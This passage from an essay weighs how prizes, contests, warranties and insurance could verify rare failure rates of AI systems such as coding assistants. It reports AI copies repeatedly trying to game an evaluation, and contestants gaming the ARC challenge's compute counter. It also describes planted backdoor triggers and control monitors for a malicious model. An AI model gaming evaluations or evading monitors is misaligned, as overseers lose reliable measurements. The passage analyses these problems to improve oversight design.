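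Even a well-designed contest can only score estimates for events whose true rates are known. Parulekar and Liu developed their method on four input distributions and then tested it on four others, which guards against tuning a method to particular events. But success on random tokens and very small models doesn't show that a method can estimate how often a large coding assistant writes an insecure password check.

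Organizers could test for rarer failures by planting them. For example, they could train a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain string, and have the generator include that string once in a trillion requests. Everyone would then know the rate of that failure without sampling. But a method that finds planted strings may still miss faults that arise by accident during training.

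The funder could also hold back part of the prize until the winning method's prediction can be checked against real use. If the method predicts that the assistant fails once in a million requests, measuring the true rate to within about 10% takes 100 million requests and a judge who catches the failures. At the 110,000 password-check requests a day assumed earlier for ChatGPT, the method's inventors would wait about two and a half years for the rest of the prize.

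## Which failure rates can a prize or a buyer check today?

A funder who wants a safer coding assistant can give developers money for research, or promise money to whoever delivers an assistant that meets a published standard. Economists call the first push funding and the second pull funding. Pull funding costs little if nobody succeeds, but it works only if someone can check whether the assistant meets the standard. For AI systems, this check is fairly easy if the standard is a failure rate of one in 100, and usually impractical if it is one in a billion.

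### What the vaccine commitment paid for

The first advance market commitment began in 2009 and was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The Center for Global Development (CGD) describes it in a 2026 post on how people who grow rich from AI could donate their money. Five governments promised $1.45 billion and the Gates Foundation $50 million, and the World Bank held the money in trust. The funders guaranteed a market for vaccines suited to low-income countries, whichever company made them. By 2020 these vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

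A vaccine qualified only if it matched a profile published beforehand, including the strains it had to protect against. The World Health Organization checked its quality, safety and efficacy, and an independent committee decided whether it met the profile. The reviewers could accept laboratory evidence, such as antibody levels, that earlier trials had linked to protection, so they didn't have to count the deaths a vaccine prevented before the funders paid.

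A commitment to buy a coding assistant could copy much of this. The funder would publish a limit of one insecure password check per million, accept any developer's assistant, deposit the money with a trustee and hire an independent auditor. But the auditor couldn't rely on a quick measurement, as vaccine testers do with antibody levels, because nobody has shown that one reliably predicts a language model's rare failures. Developers also change their models often, whereas a vaccine's formula stays the same after approval.

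The limit would be stricter than any limit a vaccine maker has to prove by counting cases before approval. If none of the 30,000 participants in a trial has a certain side effect, its rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. Health authorities look for rarer harms after people start using the vaccine.

Buying in volume would help the funder do the same, because each purchased answer is also a trial. Suppose the funder promises to add 5 cents to the price of each of the first 40 million password checks, for a total of $2 million. That is about a year's supply at the volume assumed earlier for ChatGPT. If the developer left the assistant unchanged and an accurate judge found no failures, the upper confidence bound would fall to 0.075 per million by the end of the year. The funder could hold back part of the money until then.

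CGD counts only a handful of advance market commitments (AMCs) since 2009. One is Frontier, a $1.8 billion promise to buy permanent carbon removal, led by the payments company Stripe. CGD attributes the small number to high price tags, slow design work and a lack of institutions that can run such programs. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to standardize contracts, arrange independent verification and make the payments. It also lists pull mechanisms worth $10–12 billion in total, from about $12 million for water sensors to between $4.7 billion and $6.4 billion for a universal COVID-19 vaccine. None of them concerns the safety of AI systems.

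### A contest with known answers

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge pays for estimation methods, not safe systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened it in May 2026 with a warm-up round. The long-term goal, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, is to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation.

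The contest itself sets a much simpler task. Each contestant submits a program that receives the weights of a random multilayer perceptron, the kind of network that Wu and colleagues studied. The program has to return the average value of every unit over normally distributed inputs. Only the last layer counts toward the score:

score = mean squared error × share of the compute budget used

Lower scores are better, and a floor on the budget share prevents an inaccurate program from winning by using very little of the budget. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its answer with zeros.

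| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer × layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| The same budget in ordinary runs of the network | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prizes for the best scores | none | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |

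Awards of $500 to $5,000 for helpful contributions bring the total above $150,000.

No simple formula gives the true averages, so the organizers estimate them from a very large sample. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the budget for these reference values is about 15,000 times the contestants' budget, which implies roughly a billion runs per network. In Phase 1, a contestant who spent the whole budget on plain sampling could expect a mean squared error of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The mean squared error of the reference values was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, small enough to rank methods hundreds of times more accurate than sampling.

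Contestants see their scores on a public leaderboard, but those scores don't decide the prizes. According to AIcrowd, each team names one submission for the final ranking. The organizers run it on new networks generated from a previously unused random seed. If two teams finish very close together, the organizers generate more networks to separate them.

### Policing the compute counter

The ranking depends on counting each program's operations correctly. ARC warned at the start that its counting software was "definitely hackable", for example by a program that changes the count in the computer's memory. ARC made contestants responsible for avoiding such tricks, even if a language model wrote their code.

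In Phase 1, programs could also do computation that the counter didn't measure, and the grader penalized them for the time it took. Some contestants found ways to benefit from this. In its *Phase 1 update*, AIcrowd reminded them that this time was for routine work such as moving data, and threatened to raise the penalty for submissions deliberately designed to exploit the gap. The organizers also extended the deadline to August 10 and acknowledged in a forum thread, *Request to extend the deadline of Phase 1*, that recent submissions had revealed several loopholes.

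Another thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, shows why the private networks were necessary. The grader ran every submission on 50 public and 50 private networks. A contestant noticed a submission that used the same number of operations on all the private networks but varying numbers on the public ones. He thought this was very unlikely to be chance and suspected the program treated the public networks specially.

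jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, summarized the contestants' published methods with the help of a language model. The two best scores on the public leaderboard were 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, while one of the best entries with a published explanation scored about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The organizers removed both leaders in a final rescoring. jamesrahenry found no published technique that could account for their results and no public explanation of how they worked.

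The organizers' automatic filters also rejected some legitimate submissions. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) let teams nominate rejected submissions in case the work was legitimate.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) requires contestants to do all computation through the counter, and bans compiled code, parallel threads and any other method the counter misses. A program may run for at most 0.4 seconds per network outside the counter, and only to organize its work. Each team may submit ten programs a day, down from 50. Automated checks screen every submission, and a person reviews the cases these checks can't resolve, sometimes after the score has appeared on the leaderboard.

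The organizers had to rewrite the rules after contestants spent weeks looking for gaps, even though an operation is much easier to define than an insecure password check. A funder who plans a prize for low failure rates should expect similar problems and hold a trial round with little or no money at stake.

### The winning methods and the ones ARC wanted

ARC allowed any method but expected the best ones to work from the weights alone. In Phase 1, however, the leading methods were mostly refined versions of sampling. By mid-August, the most accurate published method had a mean squared error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter of the error plain sampling would have with the full budget. It spreads the inputs evenly instead of drawing them independently and skips units that rarely activate.

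The cumulant methods performed poorly on networks with 32 layers. jamesrahenry reports that one team reduced the error of ARC's approach by 77%, but the result was still about eight times worse than evenly spread sampling on the same networks. So the organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. This suits a sponsor who wants to develop a particular kind of method, but a buyer who wants to know which method is most accurate should choose test cases without regard to which methods they favor.

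The separate prize for an algorithmic contribution also lets ARC reward what the score doesn't measure. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it goes to the method that ARC thinks most improves the understanding of estimation from weights. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code. It will probably read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first, and it asks contestants to say how much of the work a language model did. Contestants can't check ARC's choice of winner themselves, so they have to trust the judges.

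Phase 2 submissions were due on October 17, but the organizers extended the deadline. Most of the write-ups that contestants posted on AIcrowd's forum in late October and early November describe cumulant methods. Two titles claim errors of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. One contestant expected the organizers to name the winners on November 15, but the forum's recent threads included no announcement on November 16.

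### From average activations to failure rates

A program that wins this contest may be no use for certifying a coding assistant, because the contest scores estimates of average activations in random networks rather than of rare failures in trained ones. If contestants had to estimate a failure rate of one in a million with the same budget, plain sampling with 65,000 runs would have a standard error of about four per million. If the best published method from Phase 1 kept its advantage over plain sampling, which nobody has tested, its standard error would be about two per million, twice the rate itself.

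A contest with trained networks would be closer to the goal but harder to design. Contestants could train a predictor on many similar networks beforehand and do well without any general method for analyzing weights.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to estimate very low failure rates. Researchers would monitor a model's training to detect new structure and use it to improve an estimator. They would use the estimator and a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then train the model to reduce that estimate. Because this training would also reward any change that makes the estimate wrongly low, a buyer's acceptance test would need a different estimator or fresh samples.

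Contests that do use trained systems measure much higher failure rates:

- Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which runs from September to November 2026, asks contestants to predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. It scores them on unpublished answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This works for common errors. If a system failed once in a million times, a contestant who always predicted zero would score 10⁻⁶, and one who knew the true rate would do better by only 10⁻¹².
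- The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) asked teams to remove hidden triggers from models while keeping the models useful. The winner scored 90.98 out of 100 on a combined measure of both.
- *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports on a contest in abstract puzzles, run by an organization unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. The best of 15,154 entries solved 24% of the private tasks. There were 120 of these, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the failure rate was below 2.5%.

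### Should funders pay for AI safety results?

Supporters of pull funding argue that it reaches people whom grantmakers don't know, and that investors will finance promising contestants for a share of the prize. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, adds that philanthropists whose investments grow quickly do better to pay later. He thinks prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner and solutions are easy to verify.

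He also lists the drawbacks of prizes. Contestants exploit badly written winning conditions, keep useful findings secret and repeat each other's work. Some of the best candidates can't afford to work for years on the chance of a prize, so he suggests combining prizes with grants and paying for partial results that teams agree to share.

His main conclusion is that a funder can specify some targets much better than others. He considers hardware that verifies how a data center uses its chips the most promising target, because engineers can describe in detail what it has to do. For example, a funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data center run AI models but not train them. He doubts that anyone can write a sufficiently detailed technical standard for alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. A funder could instead pay billions once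 a diverse panel of researchers agreed that alignment was solved, but he thinks one big prize at the end would be a poor fit for the many small advances he expects.

OscarD places AI control between these two. AI control means preventing harm by a model that may be working against its users. In his example, contestants use a weak model to build a supervisor that must flag a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and within a limited compute budget.

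This is already a failure-rate criterion. If the supervisor may miss at most one malicious action in 100 and stop at most one harmless action in 1,000, testing it on about 300 malicious and 3,000 harmless actions is enough to check both limits, provided the supervisor makes no mistakes. But a researcher would have to train the stronger model to misbehave for the test, and a supervisor that catches this staged behavior might miss real misbehavior.

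Hardware is easier to specify, but it has to withstand deliberate attacks. A test of a chip monitor could support a claim that fewer than 1% of attackers of a certain kind succeed, but not that fewer than one in a million do, because that would take three million independent attackers.

In an experiment at Anthropic, AI systems repeatedly tried to game an evaluation even though it had a clear numerical target. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the company had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways a weak model can teach a stronger one to judge chat responses. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

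When Anthropic applied the best method to its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was not statistically significant. The company had tried only one simple way of measuring the effect, so another might have shown a benefit. Still, a prize for the highest score would have gone to a method with no demonstrated value for the product. To avoid this, a funder can test the method on the system they want to improve and make part of the payment depend on the result.

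The size of the prize may matter less than funders think. In a comment on OscarD's post, Austin argues that organizers have to recruit entrants actively and give them quick feedback. He thinks some essay contests with large prizes produced less than a book review contest with much smaller ones.

### Testing before use or paying after harm

Numerical limits on failure rates already exist in the test rules for American voting machines, the licensing of Sizewell B and AILuminate's top grade for chatbots. A seller has to meet such a limit before customers can rely on the certificate.

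A seller can also promise to pay for failures after they happen, in a warranty, or a court can hold him liable for them. If he pays an amount L for each proven failure, and customers can prove a share s of all failures, the expected cost per request is

s · p · L

With a payment of $10,000 and s at 100%, an assistant that fails once in a million requests costs the seller an average of one cent per request. One that fails once in 10,000 costs a dollar. A seller who knows his assistant fails that often would lose money by selling the warranty for two cents, so the buyer can infer something about the failure rate from the price, even without a test.

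A warranty also covers real use rather than the test. In the earlier example of the old programs, a change in customers' requests makes the assistant fail a hundred times as often. A certificate based on the old requests doesn't protect the new customers. Under a warranty, the seller pays a hundred times as much, so he has a strong reason to fix the assistant or refuse such requests.

But a warranty pays only if someone notices the failure and traces it to the seller. A company whose passwords leak may never find out that the assistant wrote the faulty code. If customers can prove only one failure in 20, the warranty has to pay $200,000 for each proven failure to give the seller the same incentive as paying $10,000 for every failure.

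The seller must also be able to pay for the harm. Suppose a failure costs a billion dollars and the seller has only $10 million. At a failure rate of one in a million, the expected harm is $1,000 per request, but his expected loss is at most $10. He therefore has little financial reason to prevent the other 99% of the harm. And when a failure kills people, payment can't undo the damage.

An insurer can take over the risk but needs some idea of the failure rate. Three million failure-free trials support an upper bound of one in a million, so if each failure costs $10,000, a premium of one cent per request should cover the expected claims. The insurer can lower the premium as real use provides more evidence. The insurer also has to prepare for failures that cluster, since an average of 40 failures a year could mean 400 in one year of a decade and none in the other nine. Claims would still average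 $400,000 a year, but the insurer would need $4 million in the bad year.

A buyer of the coding assistant can combine a test with a warranty. The test, run before the purchase, puts an upper bound on the failure rate on known requests, and the warranty covers later changes in the requests or the model. If a failure would be one that nobody can pay for or reverse, the test has to happen before the system is used.

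### Rates that are checkable now

The supply of requests limits which failure rates can be checked for the coding assistant. At 110,000 password-check requests a day, collecting the 30 million needed to check a failure rate of one in 10 million takes nine months. Collecting the three billion needed for one in a billion would take about 75 years.

Human review becomes a problem at about the same point. With the model judge assumed earlier, reviewing every false alarm takes 500 hours for a claimed failure rate of one in a million, but 500,000 hours for one in a billion. An exact checker removes most of this work. With the automated test system that Ashmore described, a 32-core computer could run three billion tests of a small control algorithm in less than four days.

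The table covers claims that a buyer could support with a 95% upper confidence bound. It leaves out estimates without such a bound, including the one-in-a-billion word probabilities that Yang and colleagues measured for a fixed prompt. Each row assumes independent trials and a judge that misses few failures. Each row also assumes an unchanged system, except the row on robotaxis, because Waymo's record combines many software versions.

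| Failure rate | System that a buyer can check now | Method | Assumption about inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Agents on long tasks, with experts judging every result | About 300 tasks without a failure | The test tasks are a random sample of the buyer's own work |
| 1 in 1,000 | Agents on tasks that a program can score | About 3,000 tasks without a failure | The same, with few tasks of new kinds |
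| 1 in 10,000 | Chatbot answers that people can judge | About 30,000 separate requests, with people reading every answer or reviewing every flag | The requests come from a recent log, and their mix stays the same |
| 1 in 100,000 | Chatbot answers on one subject, such as login code | About 300,000 separate requests, with people reviewing every flag | The same, and nobody searches for failures |
| 1 in a million | Short answers from a widely used service | About 3 million separate requests, with an exact checker or review of every flag | The same, and the model doesn't treat test requests differently |
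| 1 in 10 million | Short answers with an exactly checkable defect, such as readable passwords | About 30 million separate requests | The mix stays the same during the months of collection and afterward |
| 1 in 10 million miles | Robotaxis, for crashes with serious injuries | Counting crashes over hundreds of millions of miles | Future roads and traffic resemble those already driven |
| 1 in 100 million | Answers to a fixed order form, with an exact checker | About 300 million generated orders | Customers' orders follow the tested mix |
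| 1 in a billion | Small, fast algorithms without hidden internal state, per input | About 3 billion automated tests | The tester can generate inputs with the same distribution as in real use |
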